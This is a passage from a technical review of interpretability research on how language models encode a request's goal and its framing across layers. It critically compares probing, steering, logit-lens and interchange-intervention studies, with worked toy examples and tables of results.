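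Now suppose that, before any training, the correct partner in a goal pair leads a single wrong candidate by 0.001 at the early layer. Dividing by the temperature of 0.1 gives 0.01, so the partner gets 50.2% of the weight in the contrastive loss, barely more than the wrong candidate. At the late layer the lead is 0.1, which becomes 1 after the division, and the partner gets 73%. The late module starts with a usable signal, while the early module first has to learn larger weights. (This assumes that ReDAct doesn't rescale $v_g$ to a standard length, and the published loss doesn't.)

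Activation size also affects the reconstruction loss, since multiplying the activations by ten multiplies the starting loss by roughly a hundred. The total loss at a late layer might then fall sharply mostly because the decoder is learning to copy activations, which reveals nothing about goal and framing. A very large reconstruction loss could also slow the contrastive learning by dominating the updates to the heads, so the net effect of activation size is hard to predict.

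Researchers could test the separability explanation by rescaling the activations at every layer to the same average size before training and plotting each loss term separately. The explanation would be much more plausible if the contrastive losses still fell faster near the output. Farzam and colleagues don't describe running this test.

Differences in training speed also make the layer profiles harder to interpret. Every module trained for three epochs, whether or not it had finished improving. A slow module is likely to stop further from its best performance, so its η² would be lower than the layer's activations allow. Multiplying a representation by a constant doesn't change η², but activation size could still affect the score by changing how much the module improves in three epochs.

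ReDAct had difficulty converging on some layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In a footnote, Farzam and colleagues give this as the likely reason why choosing a layer for their detector didn't help on these two models. They don't list the layers, but they chose only among those in the second half of each model, so if convergence problems affected the choice, at least some must have occurred there.

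That seems to conflict with the appendix, where layers near the output converge faster than early ones in every model tested. Both statements can be true if the failures were around the middle, or if "near the output" means only the last few layers. In either case, training doesn't get steadily easier with depth. A failed module would also leave a short bar in the profile, which could make the neighbouring bars look like a peak.

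### A peak is not a place of computation

Even if all of these problems were solved and repeated runs showed that the goal signal peaks at layer 20 of Llama-2-7B and the framing signal at layer 26, this would not show that layer 20 computes the goal and layer 26 computes the framing.

The main reason is that the residual stream carries information forward, so the goal could have entered it at layer 5 and stayed there. Farzam and colleagues themselves justify a detector that reads only the final layer by saying that this layer's activations contain information from all the previous layers.

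You might expect information that is simply carried forward to give a flat profile. It needn't, because η² is a share of the total variance, and the rest of the variance changes from layer to layer. Here is an invented example in which the model has already computed both factors by layer 18 and never changes them afterwards:

| Layer | Goal variance in $v_g$ | Other variance in $v_g$ | η² for goal | Framing variance in $v_f$ | Other variance in $v_f$ | η² for framing |
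|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 6 | **0.40** | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | **0.40** |
| 30 | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |

The goal signal peaks at layer 18 and the framing signal at layer 24, although the variance due to each factor is the same at every layer. The peaks come entirely from other information that later layers add or cancel. A well-trained goal head could filter out some of this extra variance, but the reconstruction loss encourages the heads to keep it.

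A second reason is that each layer has its own module as well as its own activations. The goal heads at layers 20 and 21, for example, start from different random weights and learn separately to recognize a goal. If the score rises from one layer to the next, the later activations may be more informative, or the later module may just have trained better.

Attention also moves information between tokens, which makes the profiles harder to interpret. In the film prompt, the model might identify the goal at "tablecloth" in an early layer, and attention might copy it to the last token several layers later. A profile taken at the last token would rise at that later layer. ReDAct works token by token, and Farzam and colleagues don't explain how they combine tokens when they calculate η², so their profiles could mix early computation at one token with late arrival at another.

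This matters for the claim about distinct pathways, but not much for choosing where to attach a detector, which only needs a layer where the factor is easy to read. In a transformer, two pathways would mean that one set of attention heads and feed-forward networks adds the goal to the residual stream and a largely different set adds the framing. Different peaks are neither sufficient nor necessary for this, because the same components could write both factors, as in the table, and still produce two peaks, while separate sets of components could produce peaks at the same layer.

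A better test would measure what each layer adds instead of the running total. Researchers could record the attention and feed-forward outputs, $a_t^{(\ell)}$ and $m_t^{(\ell)}$, and see which differ between the stain and hinge prompts and which differ between the film scenes and plain questions. They could then disable the components that carry the goal and check whether the framing remains. Farzam and colleagues did neither, so for now "distinct pathways" is a largely untested hypothesis based on their charts.

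### Do the middle layers hold the most meaning?

Other studies of depth give some idea of what to expect, although none measures goal and framing in the sense used here. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use an activation as a summary of a text. Their models included transformers and state-space models, a different architecture for processing sequences. Intermediate layers often gave better results than the final layer.

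Skean and colleagues also scored each layer on how much information it compressed, its geometry and how well it withstood small changes to the input. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), these scores closely tracked performance on the tasks and peaked at the same intermediate layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* also describes a study in which multilingual models' representations of different languages grew more alike through about the first three-quarters of the network, then less alike.

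These results don't fit well with the idea that meaning becomes steadily easier to separate towards the output. They don't refute it, because how fast a module trains and how useful an activation is are different measurements. But they make the missing first half of the ReDAct profiles a bigger problem, since "intermediate" layers can lie on either side of the halfway point.

Farzam and colleagues also cite *Exploring Concept Depth* (2025), in which Jin and colleagues probed models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families and found that simple distinctions could usually be read from shallower layers than complex ones. Difficulty could therefore also explain why the goal and framing signals peak at different layers. Telling a request about a stain from one about a hinge may be easier than telling a request for fiction from a request for advice that mentions fiction. If so, an easier pair of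 framings or a harder pair of goals might reverse the order of the peaks.

### Syntax and meaning at different depths

The closest parallel to comparing goal and framing is a study of sentence structure and meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used about 2,000 short English sentences, each matched with another sentence of the same structure and with a paraphrase. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" is matched with "We can barely see the stars", which has the same sequence of parts of speech, and with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care". They mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and repeated the analysis on Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

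They didn't train a module. To isolate structure, they averaged the activations of several sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that the different meanings would mostly cancel. To isolate meaning, they averaged the activations of one sentence's translations into six languages. They call these averages centroids. They could then remove the part of a sentence's activation $X$ that lies along a centroid $C$:

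$$X \;\rightarrow\; X - \frac{X \cdot C}{|C|^2}\, C.$$

For example, if $X$ is (3, 4) and the centroid points along (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 4). If removing a sentence's meaning centroid makes its paraphrases look less alike, and removing another sentence's centroid has a smaller effect, the first centroid must have captured something about the sentence's meaning.

Acevedo and colleagues compared layers by checking whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have partners that are close neighbours in the other. The similarity score is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 when all the nearest neighbours match. When they concatenated the activations of the last six tokens in DeepSeek-V3, sentences with the same structure scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and the score clearly fell only at the last layer.

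This comparison avoids two of the problems with the ReDAct profiles. It includes every layer, and the growth of activations with depth can't explain the results, because Acevedo and colleagues clipped extreme values and scaled the activations to the same length before measuring distances. The shape of the paraphrase curve also fits the earlier point about the residual stream. They suggest that the network carries the meaning built in its central layers forward almost to the end.

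The details depend on the model and on how the researchers combine the tokens. In Gemma-3-12B, the similarity of paraphrases peaked much earlier than in the other two models, then dropped to a low point that the others lack. Averaging the tokens instead of joining them raised the scores for paraphrases and lowered those for shared structure, although the latter stayed above 0.4. This makes sense because averaging discards word order, which matters for structure and often differs between paraphrases. A depth profile for goal and framing could easily vary in the same way, so it would help to know how ReDAct combines tokens when computing its scores.

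Acevedo and colleagues also asked whether structure and meaning can be removed separately. They used two tests, identifying a sentence's structure from 96 possibilities and finding its paraphrase among the three closest candidates. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, with each score taken from its best layer:

| What they removed | Structure identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
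| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Structure centroid | 10% | 90% |

The separation is impressive for such a simple method. Removing the structure nearly destroyed the first ability and slightly improved the second. In the similarity scores, though, removing structure made paraphrases noticeably less alike in the central layers, while removing meaning barely affected the similarity of sentences with the same structure. Acevedo and colleagues take this as evidence that structure is the more independent of the two. The table doesn't show that asymmetry, so the conclusion seems to depend on the measure. Even in the central layers, the centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations.

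Framing can change a prompt's meaning as well as its structure, so meaning and structure can't be equated with goal and framing. A film scene with a butler and a maid, for example, differs from a plain question in both meaning and grammar, and a paraphrase usually keeps both the goal and the framing. The study is more useful for checking what ReDAct's framing head has learned. Like Wibisono and Wang's style representation, the head may have captured mostly grammar. If so, the framing signal should resemble the structure curve, which is already high in the earliest layers and stays high. A framing signal that was weak in the early layers and became strong only in the middle would suggest that the head had learned something more abstract. Profiles for the first half of the network would help distinguish these possibilities.

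### One property with two peaks

The depth at which a signal appears can also depend on what counts as appearing. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) replicated an earlier analysis of how Llama-3-8B learns a task from examples in its prompt. The model had to sort three sets of texts, one by sentiment, one by news topic and one by question type. Question type is the closest of these to a goal, since it separates, for example, questions whose answer is a place from those whose answer is a number.

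At each layer, they measured how accurately a trained linear probe recognized the correct class and how closely the activation pointed towards the correct label's output vector. Llama-3-8B has one output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the final activation.

On all three tasks, probe accuracy peaked in the early-to-middle layers, but the activations became aligned with the correct output only in the final layers. Probes could therefore read the class from the activations long before it took the form the model needs to write its answer. As a result, where the class appears to be in the network depends on which of the two measurements is used.

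In another experiment, Choraria and colleagues averaged the change that examples in the prompt made to the activations at a given layer. They added this average to the activation of a new text without examples, then scored the possible labels directly with the output vectors. This method reached about 86% accuracy on the sentiment task, compared with about 95% for the model itself with examples in the prompt. Across the three tasks, the method worked with changes taken from layer 20 onwards, a relative depth of about 0.63 or more.

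Two peaks in the ReDAct results don't imply two separate mechanisms, because a single property can have two peaks. ReDAct applies the same kind of measurement to goal and framing, but its two heads learn from different pairs and may rely on different kinds of cues. If the goal head used cues like those a linear probe finds, and the framing head used signs of what the model was about to write, as it might with film prompts, that alone would make their profiles differ.

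Second, the probe results count against the idea that categories generally become more separable towards the output. They come from Llama-3-8B, one of the models Farzam and colleagues used. The comparison isn't exact, since two to six broad classes are much easier to tell apart than hundreds of specific goals, and the prompts contained worked examples. But the results suggest that a simple goal probe might do well in the half of the network that the charts omit.

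### Separate factors in the same layer

Factors can also be separate without appearing at different depths. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with one to four layers on artificial sequences. Five hidden processes generated each sequence, and every token encoded the current output of all five. The transformers received each token only as an arbitrary number, such as 347, with no indication that it had five parts.

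A transformer could track the five processes jointly, which would take 242 dimensions, or separately, which would take two dimensions per process and ten in total. After the main four-layer model was trained, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its last-layer activations, close to the ten expected for separate tracking. The directions for different processes were also nearly perpendicular. The processes needed 14 dimensions when counted individually and 12 when counted together, so they overlapped only slightly.

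All five factors were therefore present at the same layer, in nearly separate parts of the activation. The separation began earlier. Shai and colleagues found that the trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, were already organized by the hidden parts. A researcher who examined only the last layer would have found the factors well separated and might have credited that layer with separating them.

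The study also bears on the claim that goal and framing representations must overlap because some combinations make no sense. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues made each process depend on the outputs of the earlier ones. The model still used only about ten dimensions, because this kind of dependence let it update its estimate of each process separately after seeing a token, without losing information. Replacing some tokens at random broke this condition, but the models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later added dimensions to recover the lost information.

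So correlated factors don't have to share directions, at least in small models and artificial data. It is unclear whether large language models store goal and framing this way. Each artificial token contained information about every factor, so the embeddings could separate the factors before any attention. But in the film prompt, the goal is spread over several words, and attention has to combine "red wine", "cotton tablecloth" and "get out" before any single activation can represent it.

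## Experiments that keep the request and change its framing

ReDAct's layer profiles depend on how well each layer's module trained. Four studies from 2026 use no such module. They change the framing of a request, read the model's activations with simple linear methods, and then alter the activations to see whether the answer changes. They find the effects of framing at very different depths, from about a third of the way through the network to the last few layers.

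### Rules, consequences and verdicts

Shi's balanced set of moral questions combines two styles (rule and consequence) with two correct verdicts (permitted and prohibited). A rule question might mention the norm of being careful around unfamiliar animals, while a typical consequence question begins "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Shi recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, after every layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, Shi trained one linear probe to classify the question's style and another to classify the verdict. The probes' weights give a style direction and a verdict direction.

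These are the correlations at the layer Shi selected for each model:

| Model | Selected layer | Style direction with style | Style direction with verdict | Verdict direction with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 (36%) | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 (34%) | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 (47%) | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 |

For Qwen, the verdict direction's correlation with style was only 0.022, so each direction is nearly uncorrelated with the other factor. Part of this separation comes from the design. The Qwen figures come from the 720 examples that trained the probes, few enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels. All four combinations of style and verdict are also equally common, so if a score has a correlation of $r$ with style, its correlation with the verdict can be at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This limit is 0.44 for Qwen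 and 0.21 for Mistral. The reported values are well below these limits, which is some evidence of separation, but the design ruled out large values.

Shi calls the two directions orthogonal because their scores are almost uncorrelated, but uncorrelated scores don't imply that the directions are at right angles. In layout B of the earlier toy model, the directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover the goal and the framing perfectly and their scores are uncorrelated, yet the angle between them is 135 degrees.

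Both probes were 100% accurate on 240 held-out questions from the same benchmarks. Word-only classifiers matched this for style, so Shi wrote 32 questions with new phrasings as a harder test of style:

| Method | Benchmark questions | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Classifier using single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Classifier using word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
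| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |

The probe got 19 of the 32 new questions right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The probe got three more questions right than the stronger word classifier, an advantage of 0.094, and five fewer than the keyword detector. Shi reports the advantage over the stronger word classifier as 0.156, but that is the advantage over the weaker one.

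A second test suggests the same dependence on wording. Shi held out each of the four scenario sources in turn and trained the probe on the other three. Accuracy on the held-out source was at least 90% in three cases but only 51.7% in the fourth, where both styles of question begin with "Given that" followed by an excuse. The probe apparently needed the opening words to differ. Its direction was still similar to the one trained on all four sources, which isn't surprising because the two shared three sources.

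I therefore think these results are good evidence that the models distinguish the two kinds of question, but weak evidence that they represent a style of moral reasoning. Shi similarly claims only "moral reasoning style sensitivity". On neutral prompts, the style direction also failed to predict which kind of reasoning the model used spontaneously.

### A sharp peak and a flat profile

Shi chose layers with the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups' average scores with the spread inside the groups:

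$$J = \frac{(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^2}{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}.$$

On held-out examples, $J$ for style in Qwen peaked at 5.58 at layer 10 and fell below 1 by layer 15. But Shi also reports correlations above 0.85 at nearly every layer in Llama and Mistral, which suggests a flat profile.

With two equally common labels, the two measures are related by $r^2 = J/(J+2)$, and $r^2$ is the same as η². Qwen's peak therefore corresponds to an η² of 0.74, and its value at layer 15 to less than 0.33. A correlation of 0.85 would require a $J$ of about 5.2, close to Qwen's peak, at every layer. Llama and Mistral may keep a signal that Qwen loses, but I think it's more likely that their correlations also come from training examples, where a probe can do well at any layer.

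Shi then steered Qwen by adding the style direction to the last prompt token at layer 10, with a strength equal to about 14% of the activation's average length, and measured the change in the log-odds of answering "acceptable" rather than "unacceptable". At a slightly lower strength, the style direction shifted the log-odds by 1.72 on average, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. So the style direction seems to affect the verdict.

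The sign of the effect is less clear. Steering moved rule questions with a permissive verdict by +2.03 in the main results but by −1.08 in the layer-by-layer results, with the same strength at the same layer. Even if the steering direction was reversed between the two experiments, the conflict would remain, because the results for consequence questions would then disagree instead.

Shi also applied the layer-10 direction at each layer from 6 to 15. At every layer, it moved rule and consequence questions by amounts that differed by 1.9 to 2.9. The gap was slightly larger at layer 15 than at layer 10, even though the Fisher ratio had fallen by more than 80%. Steering therefore may not work best at the layer where a probe detects framing most easily. Removing the directions had almost no selective effect, which suggests that the model has other ways to carry the same information.

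A final test used ten pairs of questions, each with a rule question and a consequence question that had opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers to rule questions from four to seven, while the number for consequence questions stayed at eight. Shi takes this as evidence against a general push towards "acceptable", but also suggests that the model was too confident about the consequence questions for steering to change its answers. If so, a general push could have produced the same result.

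### When the words already predict the reply

Framing is easy to detect in moral questions built from fixed templates. Bedoui and colleagues worked with more natural material, 653 emotional concerns that they had written in six framings each. They gave these to seven models of up to 9 billion parameters and sorted the replies into two broad kinds, those that offered restrained support and those that read more into the person's state of mind.

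Compared with the base version, the documentation framing multiplied the odds of an interpretive reply by about 6.1, the framing about understanding by 3.1, the one about a supportive role by 2.8 and the one about liability by 2.2. The institutional framing had no significant effect.

This order partly follows how much each framing changes the content. The documentation version (a note about a patient) changes it most, and the institutional version changes it least. In the role version, the person adds just one phrase but uses it to ask for psychologically informed guidance, so a more interpretive reply may be what they wanted.

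The main text and the appendix give different response rates. According to the main text, the documentation framing raised the rate of interpretive replies "to" 0.63 in Gemma-9B and 0.46 in Qwen-0.5B. The appendix gives 0.96 for both, up from 0.35 and 0.54 in the base version. The figures in the main text are probably increases, since the caption of the main chart describes its values as changes, but they still differ slightly from the appendix's increases of 0.61 and 0.42. The main text also describes the documentation rates as "lower", which contradicts its own chart and the regression.

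The probes in this study predicted the kind of reply, not the framing, from the activation at the last token the model generated. That activation can contain information about the whole reply, so a probe may only be detecting what the model has already written. This makes the experiment hard to compare with one that probes the prompt's activations before the model answers.

Bedoui and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of the prompt alone. Their results fill only two cells of the comparison that would be most informative:

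| Balanced accuracy | Framings seen in training | Unseen framing |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.89–0.94 | Not reported |
| Activation probe | Higher than for unseen framings, but no figure | 0.73–0.83 |

A word classifier can do well on familiar framings by learning how the model usually replies to each one. If Gemma-9B gives an interpretive reply to 96% of the patient notes, recognizing "Patient reports" is enough to predict nearly all of those replies. This shortcut doesn't work on an unseen framing, so the probes had a harder test than the word classifier. They still scored well above the 0.50–0.52 that shuffled labels gave, so something transfers between framings. We can't tell whether it goes beyond vocabulary without the missing cell in the top row. A classifier that uses the words of the *reply* would be an even better control, because the probe has access to the reply too.

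Scores varied fairly little with depth, staying between about 0.52 and 0.69 when the researchers grouped the layers by relative depth. They peaked in the middle layers for Gemma-2B and towards the end for Phi-3.5, and barely varied for the two Qwen models. All are below the 0.73 to 0.83 reported for unseen framings overall, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The flat profile would make sense if the probes were detecting words in the reply, because even early layers can collect that information.

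In the steering test, Bedoui and colleagues subtracted the direction that separates interpretive from restrained replies. Moderate strengths reduced interpretive replies in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without substantially increasing disengaged replies. Stronger steering partly reversed the improvement in several models. The test used 50 prompts per model. It had no comparison with random directions, so some of the change could be a general response to disturbing the model. It also steered the kind of reply directly, so it tells us little about whether the model represents framing separately.

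### How framing reaches a decision

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined choices between two options, such as which patient to treat first or which of two personal obligations to keep. They reframed about 24,000 scenarios in three ways. A value-tinted version retells the situation to emphasize a value such as security. A temporal version describes one option by its short-term effects and the other by its long-term effects. A vivid version turns one option into an action scene. They designed each framing to favour the option that the model had not originally chosen.

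They also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the decision. The ranges below cover the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Framing | Decisions changed by the framing | Decisions changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Temporal | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Vivid | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Comparison with the paraphrases matters a lot for interpreting these results. Vivid language changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did, and temporal framing changed 7 to 18 percentage points more. Only the value-tinted versions had a large effect in all three models.

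Some of the framings also change the facts. In one published example, an option to spend money on a community's "immediate needs" becomes an option to support its "enduring needs". This example received the highest possible quality score even though the money serves a different purpose. A model that changes its decision in such a case may be responding sensibly to a different option.

To see where the decision changes inside the model, Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes the activation at an intermediate layer and applies the model's output vectors to it, as if the network ended there. At the token where the model is about to choose, it gives a score for each option. They then calculated how much framing changed the lead of the original choice $o$ over the alternative $a$:

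$$\Delta = (\ell_o^{\text{framed}} - \ell_a^{\text{framed}}) - (\ell_o^{\text{plain}} - \ell_a^{\text{plain}}).$$

Suppose the original choice scores 3 and the alternative scores 1 with the plain prompt, but they score 2 and 2.5 with the framed prompt. The original choice's lead falls from 2 to −0.5, so $\Delta$ is −2.5.

The researchers compared scenarios where the decision flipped with those where it didn't. The gap in $\Delta$ stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then widened in the last few. Temporal framing produced the largest gaps, about 0.25 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen. It also brought words such as "immediate" and "instantly" to the top of the lens's predictions in Mistral. Value-tinted framing had a modest effect from the middle layers onwards. The researchers conclude that framing leaves the model's intermediate representation of meaning unchanged and acts mainly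 in the final stages.

I don't think the lens can support that conclusion. At the last layer, it gives essentially the scores that determine the model's choice, and the researchers sorted the scenarios by whether that choice changed, so the two groups almost have to differ there. A gap of zero in the middle layers is also weak evidence that framing is absent from them, because the lens detects only information that already aligns with the output vectors. Choraria and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's activations contained the correct class many layers before they aligned with those vectors.

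The study's own intervention, VALIGN, suggests that framing matters earlier. It alters the activation at 64–69% of depth, first adding a direction based on the model's description of its own values, then removing the four directions along which temporal and vivid framing change the activations most. It also adds an instruction to rely on core values. These steps together reduced the overall share of changed decisions from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral, and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen.

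In Llama, temporal framing changed 30.2% of decisions without any intervention, 13.3% with the full method, and 45.6% when the removal step was left out. The four removed directions therefore seem to matter at two-thirds of the model's depth, before the lens shows a clear gap. Removing four random directions instead would be a useful check. The benefit of changing activations also varies by model. In Qwen, a general instruction about values in the system prompt reduced the overall rate to 22.0% by itself, about one point higher than with the full method.

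### A preference that stays readable

The studies so far look for differences between framings. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for something that stays the same. They collected 220 questions with no agreed answer, on subjects from student debt to software design, and made six models choose a side. In new conversations, they then presented each question in three framings:

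- **Advocacy** asks for the strongest argument for a given side.
- **Hypothetical** says that someone has asked the user the question, that the user leans towards one side, and that they want help thinking it through.
- **Advice** makes the user the person who has to decide.

Two AI judges scored how strongly each reply supported either side, from −4 to +4. The researchers set the signs so that positive scores favour the model's own choice. They then compared the reply to a user on the model's side with the reply to a user on the other side. The average of the two scores measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference measures the influence of the user's. For example, scores of +4 and +1 give 2.5 for the model's position and 1.5 for the user's. Scores of +4 and −4 give 0 and 4, so the model argued equally hard for whichever side the user named.

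In the advocacy framing, the average user influence was 3.87 and own influence was close to zero. The hypothetical framing revealed differences between models. On public policy, Grok 4.6 had an own influence of 1.52 and a user influence of 1.41, compared with 0.30 and 3.04 for Ministral 14B. Advocacy and advice are different tasks as well as different framings, so the difference in behaviour is less surprising than how much the activations have in common.

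Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on three models with public weights to predict whether the side named in the prompt matched the model's earlier choice, a label fixed before the model replied. The probes used activations from the end of the stated view and from the token where the reply begins. On the policy questions, a probe identified Ministral's own side with 0.88 accuracy, compared with a baseline of 0.53, even though the model's replies mostly followed the user.

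A probe trained on one framing also worked on the other two, and the directions from the three framings were similar. Probes trained on some subjects also worked on others, but their directions differed. The transfer across framings is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a representation that ignores framing. However, this representation doesn't capture the goal, because it reflects how the request relates to the model's preference, not what the user wants.

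Word cues could still contribute to the probe's accuracy. If a model usually prefers the more cautious statement, a probe might learn to recognize cautious wording. The probe beat chance for each of the two opposing sides separately, which rules out a simple bias towards one side's text. A word-only classifier trained on the same labels would test the remaining possibilities.

### Reversing advice but not advocacy

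To steer the model, Pradhan and colleagues computed the difference between its average activations when it agreed with the request and when it disagreed. They shifted the activations at two layers along this difference, away from the model's own opinion, for every token of the prompt and the reply. At full strength, the shift was three times the normal gap between agreement and disagreement.

In the hypothetical framing, this reversed Qwen3.8-27B's average support for its own side from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's support also reversed, while Muse Glimmer 30B's barely changed. A push of half the strength had an intermediate effect. Pushing equally hard in a random direction had little effect, as did deleting the agreement direction, much as in Shi's experiment. About half of Ministral's replies became garbled at full strength, and the researchers excluded these. The half-strength result is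 better evidence for Ministral, because 96% of its replies remained usable and its support shifted the same way.

The same push had little effect on advocacy. The researchers conclude that the model computes its agreement in every framing but uses it only in some. But the advocacy test is weak evidence for this. The researchers steered only the requests to argue *against* the model's own side, pushing towards agreement. The models were already arguing the requested side about as strongly as the scale allows, so more agreement could hardly show up in the scores.

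A better test would ask the model to argue for its own side while pushing it towards disagreement. If the argument stayed just as strong, the signal would seem to be unused. Qwen's result also deserves more attention, because the trace of its own side in advocacy rose from 0.03 to 0.50. If this trace is the average of the two replies and only one was steered, that reply moved by almost a full point on the scale.

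### Why the depth profiles disagree

Gao and colleagues' comparison of two multiple-choice instructions adds another depth profile. They read an extra, untrained token at the end of each prompt. The framings were mixed together in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, clearly separate in the middle and less separate near the output. Here are all the profiles together:

| Study | What the labels describe | Token read | Layers covered | Where the signal is clearest |
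|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi | Rule or consequence question | Last prompt token | All | 34–47% of depth |
| Gao and colleagues | Correct or incorrect options | Extra token after the prompt | All | 39–71% in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Agreement with the model's own choice | End of stated view, start of reply | All | Around the middle |
| Bedoui and colleagues | Kind of reply | Last token of the reply | All, in groups | Fairly flat |
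| Hwang and colleagues | Whether the decision flips | Decision token | All | Last few layers |
| Farzam and colleagues | Goal and framing | Unclear for the profiles | Second half | Different peaks for goal and framing |

Differences between models can't fully explain why the signal is clearest at different layers. Several studies use versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but the signal is clearest at layer 10 for Shi, at layers 11 to 20 for Gao and colleagues, and in the last few layers for Hwang and colleagues.

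Most of the disagreement probably comes from the labels. A model can detect a rule question as soon as it has processed the wording, but it has to compare the options before its decision can flip. An early peak for the wording is therefore compatible with a late one for the decision, and the two could even be stages of the same process.

The choice of token also affects how well a probe works. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in social media posts. With a difference-of-averages direction, the last token and an average over all tokens gave similar results in the early layers, with an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token rose to about 0.8 and generally did better than the all-token average.

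**The range of layers** a chart covers can exclude a peak. A chart of only the second half of Qwen, like ReDAct's, would start at layer 15 and miss Shi's peak at layer 10.

Models tend to detect word cues in early layers. The framings in Shi's templates and in Gao and colleagues' instructions differ by a few fixed words, which a model can detect without understanding much of the scenario. GoalFrameBench has more varied scenarios but also repeats stock phrases, so its framing signal could combine cues from early and late layers.

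A more basic problem with comparing these profiles is that "framing" may not be a single property. Yao and colleagues trained probes on rhetorical questions from Twitter and Reddit and tested each on the other dataset. The AUROC was still 0.7 to 0.8, but when both probes ranked the same posts, the overlap between their top fifths was often below 0.2 (the number of posts in both groups divided by the number in at least one). Among the Reddit posts, the probe trained on Reddit gave high scores to long arguments built around rhetorical questions, while the one trained on Twitter gave high scores to short remarks such as "Wait, what?"

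A framing probe could likewise pass a transfer test while responding to different features in each dataset. Farzam and colleagues could check this by running Shi's questions through their existing ReDAct modules for Qwen2.5-7B. If $v_f$ separated rule questions from consequence questions, and ranked them much as Shi's direction does, the two studies would share a signal whose depth researchers could compare.

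## Testing whether the model uses the separated information

A framing signal can be easy to read at some layer without affecting the model's output. Suppose an activation had three numbers, $(f, f, g)$, where $f$ stands for the framing and $g$ for the goal, and later layers used only the last two. A probe on the first number would identify the framing every time, but changing that number wouldn't affect the output. The residual stream of a real model has plenty of room for unused information like this. For example, traces of the word "butler" may remain there even when they don't affect the next words.

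To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. With steering, the change is

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output, so the test needs random directions of the same strength for comparison. A strong push can also produce an activation that no real prompt would, in which case success shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from what it normally does.

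An interchange intervention takes the new value from a real prompt. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt and stores part of its activation, then runs the model on a base prompt and overwrites the same part. For a single direction $u$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + u\,u^\top(h^{\text{donor}} - h).$$

A representation can pass every reading test and still be the wrong thing to overwrite. In layout B of the earlier toy model, the activation was $(g+f,\; f)$, so the second number depends only on the framing. The plain stain question is (0, −1) and the hinge film scene is (0, 1). Copying the second number from the film scene into the stain question gives (0, 1), which is the activation for the *hinge* film scene, so the task has changed even though the copied number contained no information about it. A correct swap would also change the first number, giving (2, 1).

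### Moving Paris to Asia

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for interchange interventions on things that have several attributes, such as cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. The aim is to change one attribute and leave the others alone. For the continent of a city, the procedure on Llama-2-7B goes like this:

1. Give the model the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of", which it would normally complete with "Europe".
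2. Run it on "Tokyo is a large city" and store the activation at the last token of "Tokyo".
3. Copy the supposed continent part of that activation into the activation for "Paris" at the same layer. The model should now answer "Asia".
4. Make the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak". It should still answer "French", not "Japanese".

The last step distinguishes a continent representation from one that simply turns Paris into Tokyo. Let $A$ be the attribute that the swap targets, and let $A_E$ and $A_{E'}$ be its values for the base and donor entities. The two scores are

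$$\text{Cause} = \Pr(\text{answer about } A \text{ becomes } A_{E'}),$$

$$\text{Isolate} = \text{average over other attributes } A^* \text{ of } \Pr(\text{answer about } A^* \text{ stays } A^*_E).$$

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Isolate scores. If a swap changes 80 of 100 continent answers to the donor's continent and leaves 60 of 100 other answers unchanged, Cause is 0.8, Isolate is 0.6 and Disentangle is 0.7.

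That 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because even a swap that does nothing averages 0.5. It has a Cause of 0 and an Isolate of 1, if the model answered correctly to begin with. A swap that changes every attribute also averages 0.5, with a Cause of 1 and an Isolate of 0, so a useful method has to score well above that.

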